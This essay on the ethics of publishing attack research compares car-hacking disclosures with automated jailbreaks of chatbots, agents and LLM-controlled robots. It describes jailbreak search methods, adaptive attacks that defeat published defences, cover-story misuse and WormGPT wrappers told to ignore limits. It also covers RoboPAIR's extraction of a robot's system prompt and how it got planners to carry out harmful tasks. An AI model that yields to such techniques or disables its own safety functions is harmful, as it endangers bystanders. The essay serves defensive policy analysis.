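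Miller, a former National Security Agency hacker then working at Twitter, and Valasek, of the security firm IOActive, published much more. With a grant from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, they attacked a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius and released their tools and the exact commands. Valasek and Miller (2015) write in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* that many researchers have used these tools and that NHTSA, the US road safety agency, uses them for testing. This is their own account, but a regulator's use of the tools would be good evidence of defensive value.

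Those attacks needed a physical connection to the car, so carmakers dismissed them. Toyota replied that the industry's concern was remote hacking and that its own systems were secure. Miller and Valasek therefore set out to attack an unaltered car remotely. They chose a 2014 Jeep Cherokee because their survey of many models suggested it would present few obstacles. Its entertainment system, Uconnect, had a mobile connection and was linked to the networks that carried commands to the brakes and steering.

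### The warnings to Fiat Chrysler

Fiat Chrysler, which makes Jeeps, already knew about part of the problem. According to a chronology its American arm wrote for regulators (FCA US, 2015), an outside firm testing the radio's security found in January 2014 that the radio accepted commands from unknown senders through a connection that should have been closed. The supplier, Harman, began work on improvements at once, and the first went into new cars that July. Owners of the 2013 and 2014 models had to wait another year.

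Miller and Valasek sent Fiat Chrysler their first report in October 2014. In March 2015 they told the company that they could send commands to the car's internal network and would present the work at two conferences in August. In May they added that an attacker could get in over the mobile network, not just over short-range Wi-Fi. Fiat Chrysler released a software update on 16 July, and Wired published an article about the attack on 21 July. The company therefore had nine months' notice of the first flaw but less than the customary 90 days' notice of the most dangerous finding.

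NHTSA learned of the flaw only in July 2015, 18 months after Fiat Chrysler did. US law gives carmakers five days to report a safety defect, but Fiat Chrysler argued that this was not one. According to Claims Journal (2015), the company said it contacted the agency after learning that the researchers planned to go public. The planned publication seems to have prompted the company to notify NHTSA, which the private reports had not, although the company says it was already working on a fix.

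### What Miller and Valasek withheld

The paper they released in August is more than 90 pages long. It names the car, explains the research in detail and includes code for getting into the entertainment system. Valasek told Autoblog (2015) that they would leave out details crucial to repeating the remote attack, because some cars would still be unrepaired. According to Wired, the missing part was the altered software that let commands pass from the entertainment system to the rest of the car. Insurance Journal reports that the researchers thought other highly skilled hackers would need months to recreate this step.

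A reader attacking an unrepaired car could thus cause a nuisance fairly easily but would have to do difficult work to reach the brakes. Andy Greenberg, the Wired journalist who drove the Jeep in the demonstration, told PBS News Hour that the release would let other researchers examine and test the work without making it easy to copy. Fiat Chrysler still objected to publishing any instructions that might help criminals. Miller and Valasek had also said that their code would work on other types of vehicle with modest changes, which would have exposed other carmakers' customers. Krisher (2016) reports that NHTSA later found no reason to suspect the same flaws in the units Harman supplied to other manufacturers.

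Miller and Valasek attacked the repaired Jeep again in 2016, through a cable, and gained more control over its steering. In 2017 they published a large collection of their notes and tools online, according to Naked Security's *How to hack a Jeep Cherokee*. By then nearly all the recalled vehicles had been repaired.

### The motorway demonstration

For the Wired article, Greenberg drove the Jeep on a motorway near St. Louis while the researchers controlled it from miles away. They started with the radio and the windscreen wipers. Then they disabled the transmission, and the Jeep slowed in traffic with a lorry coming up behind.

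Many readers were angry about the choice of road. *Wired Jeep hack* (Hackett, 2015) collects some of the reactions. One security researcher urged colleagues not to condone such behaviour, while another, Robert Graham, defended the test as a small risk with very large benefits. Hackett thought the warning about insecure cars was justified but suggested that an empty car park or a test track would have been safer.

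The critics had the better argument. Other drivers had not agreed to take part. Greenberg told PBS News Hour that nobody had known the road would have no hard shoulder where the Jeep lost power, and that they might all have chosen a closed course had they known how it would go. Carmakers had dismissed the earlier research because it needed a physical connection, and a remote attack on a test track would have answered that objection just as well. A test-track demonstration might have attracted less attention, though, and Greenberg still thought it important to show how frightening the attack could be.

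### How the repair reached owners

To get the first repair, owners had to download the update to a USB drive and install it themselves, or visit a dealer. Hackett criticised this because many owners would probably do neither. On the day the Wired article appeared, NHTSA asked Fiat Chrysler to run the campaign as a safety recall. The company agreed two days later but still denied that there was a defect. The recall covered about 1.4 million vehicles and was the first over cybersecurity. Fiat Chrysler mailed USB drives to the owners.

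Sprint, the mobile network that connected the cars, acted much faster. It blocked the route the researchers had used, completing the change nationwide on 23 July by the company's account and on 24 July by the researchers'. Owners did not have to do anything. According to FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), the remaining wireless risk had a range of about 30 metres and applied only to the roughly 3% of owners who subscribed to the car's Wi-Fi hotspot.

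Installing the software took much longer. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) counts 537,305 vehicles, or 38%, as remedied in October 2015. The share was 68% in January 2016, 80% in July and 96% in October. By July 2017 it was almost 99%, with 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 vehicles remedied. The remedied counts include vehicles that a mechanic inspected and found needed no repair. Remote updates may explain some of the late progress, since FCA US's *Important Safety Recall*, a letter to owners of certain 2014 Grand Cherokees, says the company had already reprogrammed their radios over the air.

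A company can fix a flaw on its own server even faster. That same summer, another researcher found a way to attack the phone app for General Motors' OnStar service. The company told Claims Journal that it learned of the attack on 29 July and had changed its server by the next morning.

### The search for criminal use

NHTSA looked for signs that anyone had attacked the recalled vehicles. *Ram Defect Investigation RQ15004*, which summarizes the inquiry, covers 30 complaints and reports in which owners suspected hacking, 26 of them submitted after the Wired article. Most concerned the radio, navigation or air conditioning, while three described engine stalls and one sudden acceleration. None matched the steering and braking effects the researchers demonstrated, and the agency did not confirm hacking in any of the cases.

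The timing suggests that the article led people to blame hackers for ordinary faults. Such attacks would also be hard to detect, because an engine stall looks much the same whatever caused it. Still, Justia's *Flynn v. FCA US LLC, No. 20-1698 (7th Cir. 2022)* (2022), which summarises a federal appeal in a lawsuit by owners of these vehicles, states that the only one successfully hacked was the Jeep in the Wired test.

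In *Research Only?*, a 2026 keynote abstract, Stefan Savage, a professor at the University of California San Diego, notes that researchers have remotely taken over several unmodified cars in the past fifteen years, yet there is little evidence that criminals have carried out similar attacks. He looks for the explanation in what makes an attack worthwhile to the attacker.

### The Kia and Hyundai thefts

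Most modern cars have an immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting without the right key. In the United States, Kia and Hyundai left it out of many cheaper models for years. CarPro reports that immobilisers were standard on only 17% of the two brands' 2011 models, compared with 92% for other brands.

Thieves in Milwaukee were exploiting this weakness on a large scale by 2021. Videos of the thefts, some showing the method, spread across the country over the next year. Many of the copycats were teenagers who wanted to drive the cars around and film themselves. KTVZ's *After a rash of stolen cars, Hyundai and Kia's new anti-theft software* reports a tenfold rise in thefts of certain models over three years and attributes it to social media posts.

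The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which insurers fund, measures thefts by the number of insurance claims per 1,000 vehicles insured for a year. IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* gives HLDI's results for Kias and Hyundais of model years 2003 to 2023. In the second half of 2023, theft claims for these cars were more than 11 times as frequent as in the first half of 2020, and more than 8 times as frequent as for other brands. Vandalism claims had risen sixfold, presumably because failed thefts leave broken windows and damaged steering columns. The increase was probably larger for the vulnerable cars, because these averages include models with immobilisers. Claims also omit thefts of cars whose owners lack theft insurance, which is optional.

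In February 2023 NHTSA linked the social media trend to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths. In October 2022, for example, four teenagers died in Buffalo, New York, when the stolen Kia they were riding in crashed. The count covers only crashes reported by early 2023, and thefts stayed high for long afterwards, so the final number is probably higher. Given such a large rise in thefts, the videos very likely contributed to at least some of the deaths, though others might have happened anyway, since people also crash cars they stole without learning how from a video.

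### Software, uptake and settlements

Both companies began offering free anti-theft software in February 2023, about two years after thefts rose sharply in Milwaukee. The update prevents the car from starting without the key in the ignition, and a window sticker warns thieves that the car has it. By December 2023, 30% of eligible Hyundais and 28% of eligible Kias in HLDI's database had the update, according to ABC News' *Software upgrades for Hyundai, Kia help cut theft rates*. VCPost's *Hyundai, Kia's Anti-Theft Software Upgrade Reduces Vehicle Theft by 64%* (2024) puts the share at about 60% by August 2024. By comparison, the Jeep recall reached 75% within nine months.

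Updated cars had 53% fewer theft claims than similar cars without the update, and 64% fewer claims for theft of the whole vehicle. A later HLDI bulletin puts the reduction in theft claims at 46% for Hyundai and 45% for Kia. All these figures compare owners who installed the software with owners who did not. Those who installed it may also be more careful about where they park, which would exaggerate the benefit, but people in high-theft areas had more reason to install it, which would hide some of the benefit. Even with the update, claims remained unusually frequent. One reason, VCPost reports, is that the protection works only if the driver locks the car with the key fob.

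NHTSA did not order a recall of the Kia and Hyundai cars, although their weakness had contributed to deaths. Attorneys general from 17 states and the District of Columbia asked for one in April 2023, but the agency said it had not found a safety defect, since the thefts were crimes by third parties. The Jeep flaw had led to a recall even though it had no known victims. Recalling the Kia and Hyundai cars would not have guaranteed faster repairs, but it would have required the companies to notify every owner and report their progress to the agency.

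Hyundai and Kia agreed in May 2023 to a class-action settlement worth about $200 million for owners. In December 2025 they settled with 35 state attorneys general and promised a free physical anti-theft part for millions of cars, including many that already had the software. The states estimated that this could cost more than $500 million. Under the same settlement, the companies must fit immobilisers to all future cars sold in the United States.

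### Why the outcomes differed

Two experts spent many months developing the Jeep attack, and the version they published lacked the hardest part. A teenager could learn the Kia and Hyundai method from a short video. This difference in required skill probably explains most of the difference in the number of attackers.

The attackers' motives differed too. A car thief gets transport, excitement or something to sell, and may win admiration online by posting a video of the theft. Crashing a stranger's Jeep from another city brings no obvious profit. The researchers explained that most attackers would have had to pick cars at random rather than target a particular owner, because a car's network address changed each time it started.

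Fiat Chrysler also had a warning and a deadline. No researcher gave Kia and Hyundai a comparable deadline, though the companies knew which cars lacked immobilisers. A warning alone might not have led to a quick repair, since they took about two years to produce the software even while thefts were soaring. A researcher who set a 90-day deadline in 2020 would probably have published the method long before there was a repair. In this case it would have been safer to warn buyers and regulators about the missing immobilisers and keep the method private indefinitely.

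The speed of repair may matter as much as the skill an attack requires. Sprint blocked the long-range Jeep attack before the researchers released their paper, so readers could not use it against cars across the country. The absence of crime is therefore weak evidence that leaving the hardest part out of the paper prevented any. Kia and Hyundai had no network that could protect every car at once. But Canada has required immobilisers in new cars since 2007, so the videos were of little use to thieves there.

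### Whether the thefts are evidence about research tools

One objection to this comparison is that no researcher released the theft method. Thieves were using it before it became famous, and the people who posted the videos were not trying to get the flaw fixed. Manufacturers also didn't need the videos as a test, because they already knew which cars had no immobiliser. The thefts are therefore poor evidence about how responsible researchers behave or how much good their tools do.

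The Kia and Hyundai thefts are better evidence about what happens once a physical attack requires no skill, because the effect of a working method does not depend on who published it. If Miller and Valasek had released a complete program for attacking unrepaired Jeeps while the cars could still be reached over the mobile network, their good intentions would not have stopped other people from running it. A tool that automates the difficult parts of an attack could make a robot as easy to misuse as the Kias and Hyundais were to steal. Attackers would still need a reason to use it, and a bored teenager has much less reason to attack a robot in a locked warehouse than to steal a car parked on the street.

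The deaths also show that attackers can cause serious harm without intending it. As far as anyone knows, the teenagers who stole the cars wanted to drive them, not to kill anyone. Pranksters and thieves can also lose control of a heavy robot, so an estimate of a robot attack tool's danger will be too low if it counts only people who intend to kill.

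## Jailbreak toolkits for chatbots and software agents

Since 2023, researchers have published programs that attack chatbots, which are learned models. Software agents, which are models that operate other programs for a user, have the same weaknesses and can do more damage because they can send payments or delete files. The work on chatbots also led directly to attacks on robots, such as RoboPAIR, which is based on PAIR, an automated chatbot jailbreak from 2023.

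### The main toolkits

*Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) introduced what the researchers describe as the first automated jailbreak for large language models. Their program searches for a string of characters that makes a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The search needs an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run, but the strings often work on other companies' models too. In the original tests, they worked on nearly 90% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5, about half to GPT-4 and 2% to Claude 2. The researchers told the affected companies before releasing the code, and argued that any determined team would have found the method.

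Two benchmarks followed in 2024. HarmBench, from the Center for AI Safety and several universities, combines 510 harmful behaviours with code for running and scoring attacks. JailbreakBench, an academic project, has 100 behaviours and a public archive of successful prompts. Researchers still use HarmBench. For example, *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests a new attack on the part of HarmBench that includes images.

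Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's garak are meant for companies that want to test a product before selling it. Microsoft released PyRIT in 2024 and reported that its testers had used it to send several thousand prompts to a Copilot assistant and score the answers within hours instead of weeks. Microsoft has since added PyRIT to its Azure cloud service. Garak, which the researcher Leon Derczynski started in 2023, runs a large collection of known attacks against a model and reports which ones work. Both tools mostly package methods that were already public, so they save an attacker effort but reveal little that is new.

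### Defences built and tested with them

The 2023 attack soon led to defences that worked well against it. SmoothLLM, which Robey and others published within a few months, cut the attack's success rate to below 1% on several models. HarmBench used the attack to train a model to resist it. The attack succeeded against that model about 6% of the time, compared with about 30% for Meta's Llama 2 chat models, although other kinds of attack succeeded much more often.

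Circuit breakers, a 2024 training method, disrupt a model's internal processing once it starts to produce harmful material. In its developers' tests on HarmBench, the average success rate of a range of attacks fell from 38% to 4% on a Llama 3 model and from 77% to 10% on a Mistral model.

These numbers did not hold against attackers who adapted. Later in 2024, human testers working with the company Scale AI bypassed several such defences through conversation in more than 70% of HarmBench cases. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attacks on 12 recent defences, including circuit breakers, each tailored to its target. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, though the original evaluations of most had reported success rates close to zero.

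A toolkit with a fixed set of attacks is therefore useful for catching old mistakes but a poor guide to new attacks. A developer who keeps training a model until every attack in HarmBench fails may have taught it little more than to recognise those attacks. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) adds that people increasingly devise the strongest attacks on language models by hand, so a defender cannot simply run a program to find them. Newer tools have automated some of that work, but a good score still shows only that the tested attacks failed.

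The safeguards on some commercial models have held up better. Anthropic screens its chatbot's inputs and outputs with classifiers, which are separate models trained partly on examples written in the style of known jailbreaks. The company reported that in a 2025 test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

The research organisation FAR.AI has since compared companies by testing how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get their models' help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). In July 2026, two of the four leading models tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood the attacks. Breaking the safeguards on the other two, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost less than $300 per model. FAR.AI also proposes a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already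 use, which suggests that the weaker companies could improve without new research.

It is hard to say how much of this progress comes from the public toolkits, because the large companies also pay outside testers and learn from attacks on their own services, and they publish little about either. The toolkits probably matter more to small firms that cannot afford their own testers, which may well include robot makers that rent their models from larger companies.

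### What criminals use

Google's threat intelligence group reported in January 2025 that people trying to misuse its Gemini models mostly made little effort. Some copied jailbreak prompts circulating online, changed a few words and failed. The published material these attackers used was finished text, so they did not need a program to generate it.

The attempts that succeeded usually involved a cover story, which a person can invent in a few minutes. In November 2025, Google described attackers who posed as students or as contestants in a hacking competition. The same month, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude against about 30 organisations by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

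Other criminals buy access to chatbots that sellers advertise as having no safeguards. Some of these chatbots run on ordinary commercial models. In 2025, the security firm Cato Networks found that two products sold as WormGPT ran on Grok and on Mixtral, an open-weight model, with added instructions to ignore the usual limits. Google reported something similar in early 2026 about Xanthorox, which its sellers had presented as a custom model.

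At least one criminal group has also written its own software. It used this program and stolen customer keys to get around the safeguards on Microsoft's image generator, and the group's customers made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft took legal action against the group and named several members in February 2025.

None of these reports describes criminals using HarmBench, JailbreakBench, PyRIT or garak. So far, their record looks more like the Basecamp modules' than Cobalt Strike's. But this evidence is weaker than it may seem, because an AI company sees the prompts that reach its service but can rarely tell whether a person or a program wrote them. Someone could also run a toolkit privately against an open-weight model, where no company would see the prompts.

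### Why disclosure deadlines suit models badly

Coordinated disclosure assumes that one vendor can fix the flaw and that users will then install the fix. Software vendors argued for decades about how long the disclosure deadline should be, but seldom disputed that a repair was possible. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warned that AI researchers had borrowed their ideas about publication from this debate. According to the paper, publishing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, but nobody should assume the same of AI research.

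One difficulty in disclosing an attack is deciding which companies to tell. The strings from the 2023 attack worked on models from several companies, and newer attacks also transfer. Zhang and colleagues trained an attack program called MM-Plan against an open-weight model from Alibaba. It then succeeded in 29.7% of attempts on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which was not used in the training. Telling only Alibaba would leave Anthropic's users exposed, but telling every company that might be affected makes a leak more likely.

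There may also be no fix. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of the 2023 attack who has broken many published defences, discussed this in a 2025 podcast interview, Metacast's *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)*. His example was images altered to make a model mislabel them. Researchers had worked on that problem for ten years, he said, and another 90 days would not help. He might still notify the developer out of courtesy, and the developer could add a filter against the particular attack, but the underlying weakness would remain.

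Developers can fix some flaws in AI systems before researchers publish them. Carlini and others found a way to extract a small part of an OpenAI model through the company's ordinary paid service. OpenAI could stop this by changing the service, so the researchers told the company first and published afterwards, much as they would have with a software flaw.

The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an AI evaluation group, separates security vulnerabilities from most problems with a model's behaviour and safeguards. It promises developers advance notice of vulnerabilities, which must be clearly undesirable, likely to cause harm soon and possible to fix. Universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, count as vulnerabilities because they are so serious. They fit the definition a little awkwardly, since a company can usually block a known universal jailbreak without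 ruling out the next one.

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it or delete the old one. A published jailbreak adds little for someone running such a model at home, because they can retrain it to stop refusing. The danger is greater when a business builds an agent on an open-weight model and an outsider attacks the agent through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in an email or web page that it reads. The outsider cannot retrain the business's copy of the model, so a published attack may be a real help.

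### The withdrawal of two Claude models

A company that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw it everywhere at once. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak one of the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the order on 30 June and access returned the next day.

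Anthropic and the Trump administration disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic called it potentially narrow and said nobody had found a universal one. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an official who blamed the company's response to the government's concerns. Each side could be right about its own part of the dispute, but they had no common scale for comparing narrow and broad jailbreaks.

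Software security has a common scale, CVSS, which rates each flaw from 0 to 10. Anthropic has published a draft framework for rating jailbreaks so that companies and governments can discuss them in the same terms. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. It considers what a jailbreak lets a user do, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A shared rating would also help researchers decide which findings deserve a long embargo, though companies would have helped write the rules for rating jailbreaks of their own models.

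### A proposal for reporting flaws

Researchers have tried to adapt disclosure to models rather than give it up. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presents a plan by 34 authors from AI, law and security. They say many researchers who find a flaw report it to nobody, or to only one developer when several have the same problem.

Under the plan, a researcher would fill in a standard form identifying the system, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the company policies it violates. If the flaw appears only some of the time, the researcher would also report how often. This is a useful addition because a model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth, while a software flaw is usually more predictable.

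A new coordination centre would pass each report to everyone who could act on it, including model developers, app makers, the sites that host models and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would set a period of secrecy before public disclosure and handle requests to extend that period.

The plan also addresses legal risk. Many companies' terms of use forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and a red-team harness may do both. Longpre and Appel want companies to promise not to sue researchers who follow published rules of testing. They also want companies to pay for reports of safety problems, as well as conventional security flaws. Anthropic does a limited version of this by taking reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, which runs such programmes.

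The centre would make it easier to know whom to tell about an attack, but it would help less with fixing the flaw. If no lasting fix exists, the warning gives recipients perhaps a few weeks to add filters. A filter that delays casual attackers is still worth having, and nobody can add one without knowing about the attack.

### Carlini's case for publishing attacks

Carlini gives a more direct defence of publication. He told Metacast that he attacks systems because he enjoys it and is good at it, and that attacks generally move the field forward. He also wants decisions about AI to be based on what is true about the models. He could not recall ever withholding an attack because it might cause harm, but said he avoids projects that look harmful from the start.

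Carlini's work on image classifiers, programs that label pictures, supports part of this case. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024), he reports that a defence accepted at a leading security conference failed completely after he changed one line of code. When he told its developers, they proposed an extra component. Without a published attack, other researchers might have built on the original defence, or a company might have relied on it.

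The argument is strongest for attacks like that one, because few people depend on a defence that exists only in a paper. It is weaker for working prompts against a product with millions of users, since success rates and a few harmless examples are usually enough to prove a paper's point. Carlini was unsure where the line should be. He said that in software security he would give the vendor time to fix the flaw, but biologists had pointed out to him that a waiting period does nothing about a method for making a new pathogen. He did not know which comparison suited AI better. He expected the field to settle its norms within a year or two, but nearly two years later companies are still proposing ways to rate a jailbreak.

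### Two release statements from 2026

MM-Plan, by Zhang and colleagues, attacks models that accept images, using requests that are harmful only when combined with a picture such as a technical drawing. It succeeded in 46.3% of attempts on Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 13.8% on GPT-5. The researchers say they will release their 440 test cases, the code and instructions for scoring answers, and the basic design of the planner, the model that prepares each attack. They will withhold the planner's trained weights because those could make misuse easier.

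Before training, the planner succeeded in only 9.7% of attempts on Claude and 0.9% on GPT-5, so most of the danger the researchers measured comes from the trained version, which they are withholding. A specialist could probably train a replacement from the paper's description, but a casual user could not. Commercial models would be little help as substitutes. GPT-5 refused all 320 times the researchers asked it to plan the attacks.

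The statement does not mention warning Anthropic, OpenAI or Google before publication, or offering the trained weights to vetted defenders. A company that wants to test its product against the strongest version would therefore have to ask the researchers for it or train its own.

Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, studied software agents in simulated workplaces such as a telecom company. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action. In their method, the target model explains why an attack failed and a separate copy writes the next attempt. This succeeded 63.2% of the time, compared with 57.3% when a separate copy did both jobs. When the target did both, the rate fell to 46.2%, partly because it often refused. A developer who tests a model by having it do both jobs could therefore overestimate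 how safe it is.

Their ethics statement recommends releasing the software in line with responsible disclosure and the benchmark's rules on data use. It does not say whom to notify, how long to wait or which parts to withhold, and the paper says elsewhere that the code is in its supplementary material. "Responsible disclosure" has a fairly clear meaning when one company can fix one flaw, but this method works on models from both OpenAI and Google, so the phrase leaves nearly every decision to whoever releases the code. The MM-Plan statement is more useful because it names the part that will stay private and gives a reason, so readers can check the choice against the results.

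## RoboPAIR: an automated jailbreak for robots, published in 2024

In October 2024, a team at the University of Pennsylvania published RoboPAIR, which the team describes as the first algorithm for jailbreaking robots controlled by language models. RoboPAIR adapts PAIR, a 2023 chatbot attack in which an attacking language model writes a request, the target model answers, and another model scores the answer. The attacking model then rewrites the request and tries again. On robots, PAIR often produced only a story about a harmful act, or code that called functions the robot did not have. RoboPAIR gives the attacking model information about the robot and adds another model that checks whether the robot could carry out the answer.

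### Three systems and 105 trials

Robey and colleagues attacked three systems. NVIDIA's Dolphins, a self-driving model that anyone can download, takes a short traffic video and a written request and returns a driving plan. The Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled research vehicle, had a planner that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Unitree Go2, a robot dog that then cost as little as $3,500, took spoken orders through a phone app.

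The researchers tested each system on seven harmful tasks. The tasks for Dolphins were collisions and traffic violations, such as driving into pedestrians at a crossing. The Jackal and the Go2 shared a list that included blocking a fire exit, secretly watching people and running into someone. The researchers tried each method five times on every task, so each method had 35 trials per system and 105 in all.

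| Method | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 | Total successes (of 105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Simple rewording by hand | 35 | 32 | 34 | 101 |
| Hand-made template | 33 | 30 | 31 | 94 |
| PAIR | 9 | 5 | 17 | 31 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 | 105 |

A successful jailbreak did not always involve a dangerous movement. For Dolphins, a written plan counted as a success, and no car moved. The Go2 had to perform the action, but several of its tasks required only a short walk.

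### What the automation added

The planners refused most direct requests. Of the nine that succeeded, five were for Dolphins to ignore a stop sign. But when a researcher reworded a request after a refusal, the planners nearly always complied, probably because the new wording contained little sign of harm.

RoboPAIR succeeded only four more times than the simple rewording, and three of those four came from a single task, covert surveillance by the Jackal. If the two methods were equally good and the trials independent, there would still be about a one-in-eight chance that all four failures came from the same method. The team adapted its hand-made template for the Go2 from a video already on YouTube.

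Publishing the algorithm added little risk for these robots, because anyone able to give them orders could probably have found a rewording that worked without any software. RoboPAIR looks far more powerful when compared with PAIR, but an attacker who can succeed by hand has no reason to use PAIR. Robey and colleagues ask whether automated attacks on robots are necessary, and conclude that such robots are "fundamentally unaligned", even when nobody is trying to deceive them.

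*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, a 2026 survey, reports that chatbot jailbreaks often produce plans a robot cannot execute, because the plans contain logical errors or invented functions. This is a reason to expect more from automation, and it explains PAIR's poor results. The hand-made methods in Robey's study mostly avoided the problem, though, presumably because the requested tasks were simple ones the robots could already do.

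A later comparison also found no clear advantage for RoboPAIR on unprotected robots. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran five attacks against a simulated household robot with a GPT-4o planner. RoboPAIR led to the intended harm in 49.7% of cases, compared with 55.3% for a hand-written template from another jailbreak study, *BadRobot* (Zhang et al.).

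Automation could matter more on a better-defended robot, because a program can keep trying after a person would have given up and can repeat the search after each repair. The evidence for this is mixed. Wang and colleagues also tested guardrails, which are programs that check a robot's orders, plans or actions and block those that seem unsafe. When a guardrail called EMBGuard checked the text of each request, RoboPAIR still caused harm in 35% of cases, compared with 6% to 21% for the other four attacks. When Llama Guard checked the requests instead, RoboPAIR caused harm in 10% of cases, the lowest rate of the five. However, the researchers had prepared RoboPAIR's requests against the unguarded planner, so these results do not show how well it would do if it adapted to a guardrail.

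### What the team released

The paper contains most of what a reader would need to repeat the attack. Its appendices include successful prompts for all three systems, the lists of harmful tasks, and instructions for the attacking model. They also include the Go2's system prompt, the hidden instructions Unitree had given the robot's language model, which the researchers got the robot to reveal.

RoboPAIR runs on ordinary commercial models and has no specially trained model to withhold, so its written instructions are most of the tool. MM-Plan, the 2026 chatbot attack, was strong because of a trained model, which its developers could withhold.

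The lead author also promised to open-source the code soon (Robey, in *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog*). It is unclear whether an official version followed, but that matters less now because Wang and colleagues supply code with their paper for the attacks they tested, including RoboPAIR.

The working prompts for the Go2 were the hardest part of the release to justify, because the robot was on sale to the public and the success rates and a general description of the method would have supported the paper's conclusions without them. The prompts probably did little damage, though, because a simple rewording also often worked on the Go2.

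### What the manufacturers learned and changed

Before publication, Robey and colleagues sent a draft to NVIDIA, Clearpath, Unitree and several AI companies. They thank representatives of the three robot and self-driving firms for discussing the work. Wojcik (2024) reports in the university's announcement, *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots*, that Penn was working with the companies to improve how they test their safety measures.

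The paper and the announcement do not mention a fix, a deadline or how much notice the companies had. Choi reports in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that the three manufacturers did not reply to a journalist's request for comment. The team clearly warned them, but there is no public evidence that any of them changed a product as a result.

Two of the three companies may have had little to repair. Clearpath built the Jackal, but the robot's planner appears to have been SPINE, an academic program that members of the same research team had helped develop. Dolphins is a research model, and NVIDIA could not have recalled copies that people had already downloaded. Only Unitree was selling a product that had been jailbroken, and it depended on OpenAI for the language model.

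Robey and colleagues describe this dependence as a general problem. Robot makers often lack the means to retrain a model, and the model's developer may not want to retrain it for one robot. But some changes need no retraining. The researchers found that the Go2's language model could turn off the robot's obstacle avoidance because Unitree had included that function in the interface. Unitree could have removed the function with a software update.

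### Whether the robots were capable of serious harm

Robey and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could enable physical harm, and that this concern is perhaps stronger for robots than for chatbots. They still argue for publication, on the grounds that robots were not yet capable of catastrophic harm, that attacks on the Jackal and the Go2 required physical access, and that research on attacks leads to better defences. They also wanted those defences to exist before robots became more capable.

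The claim about catastrophic harm was reasonable in 2024, because the three systems lacked the awareness and reasoning to carry out harmful actions without carefully targeted requests and suitable surroundings. But it doesn't cover the risk of smaller-scale harm, such as a robot injuring one person by knocking a shelf onto them.

Robots have also become more capable since then. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. General-purpose language models can now control robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had such models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, and the best one succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Both tests measured ordinary abilities, many of which a robot would also need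 to carry out a harmful plan.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the unguarded robot completed only 65% of its safe tasks, so some of the attacks on it probably failed because it could not do what the attacker wanted. Such attacks should succeed more often as robots improve. However, some newer language models are much harder to jailbreak, as FAR.AI found when it tested four leading models in 2026.

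The abilities of the robots in the study were too narrow a basis for deciding to publish, because the team could not withdraw its paper once robots improved. A better argument for publication is the need to prepare defences early. Publishing the paper gave other researchers two years to work on guardrails before the newest robots appeared.

### How much protection physical access gives

The claim that the attack required physical access was accurate for the experiments. The researchers typed requests to the Jackal and spoke to the Go2 through its app. This requirement keeps out most strangers on the internet, but not the robot's owner, a visitor or a colleague. It became less reassuring for Unitree robots when other researchers found wireless flaws in them.

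An owner who wants to hurt someone may not need a jailbreak. Robey's article describes the Thermonator, a flamethrower-carrying robot based on the Go2 that sold for less than $10,000. Its owner can control it through the app without involving a language model. A jailbreak is more useful to someone who wants the robot to navigate on its own or act while nobody is steering it. Planners are getting better at this, so jailbreaks will likely become more useful.

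### RoboGuard

There is better evidence that research on attacks leads to defences. In March 2025, five months after RoboPAIR, the same five researchers published *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), which describes a two-stage guardrail called RoboGuard.

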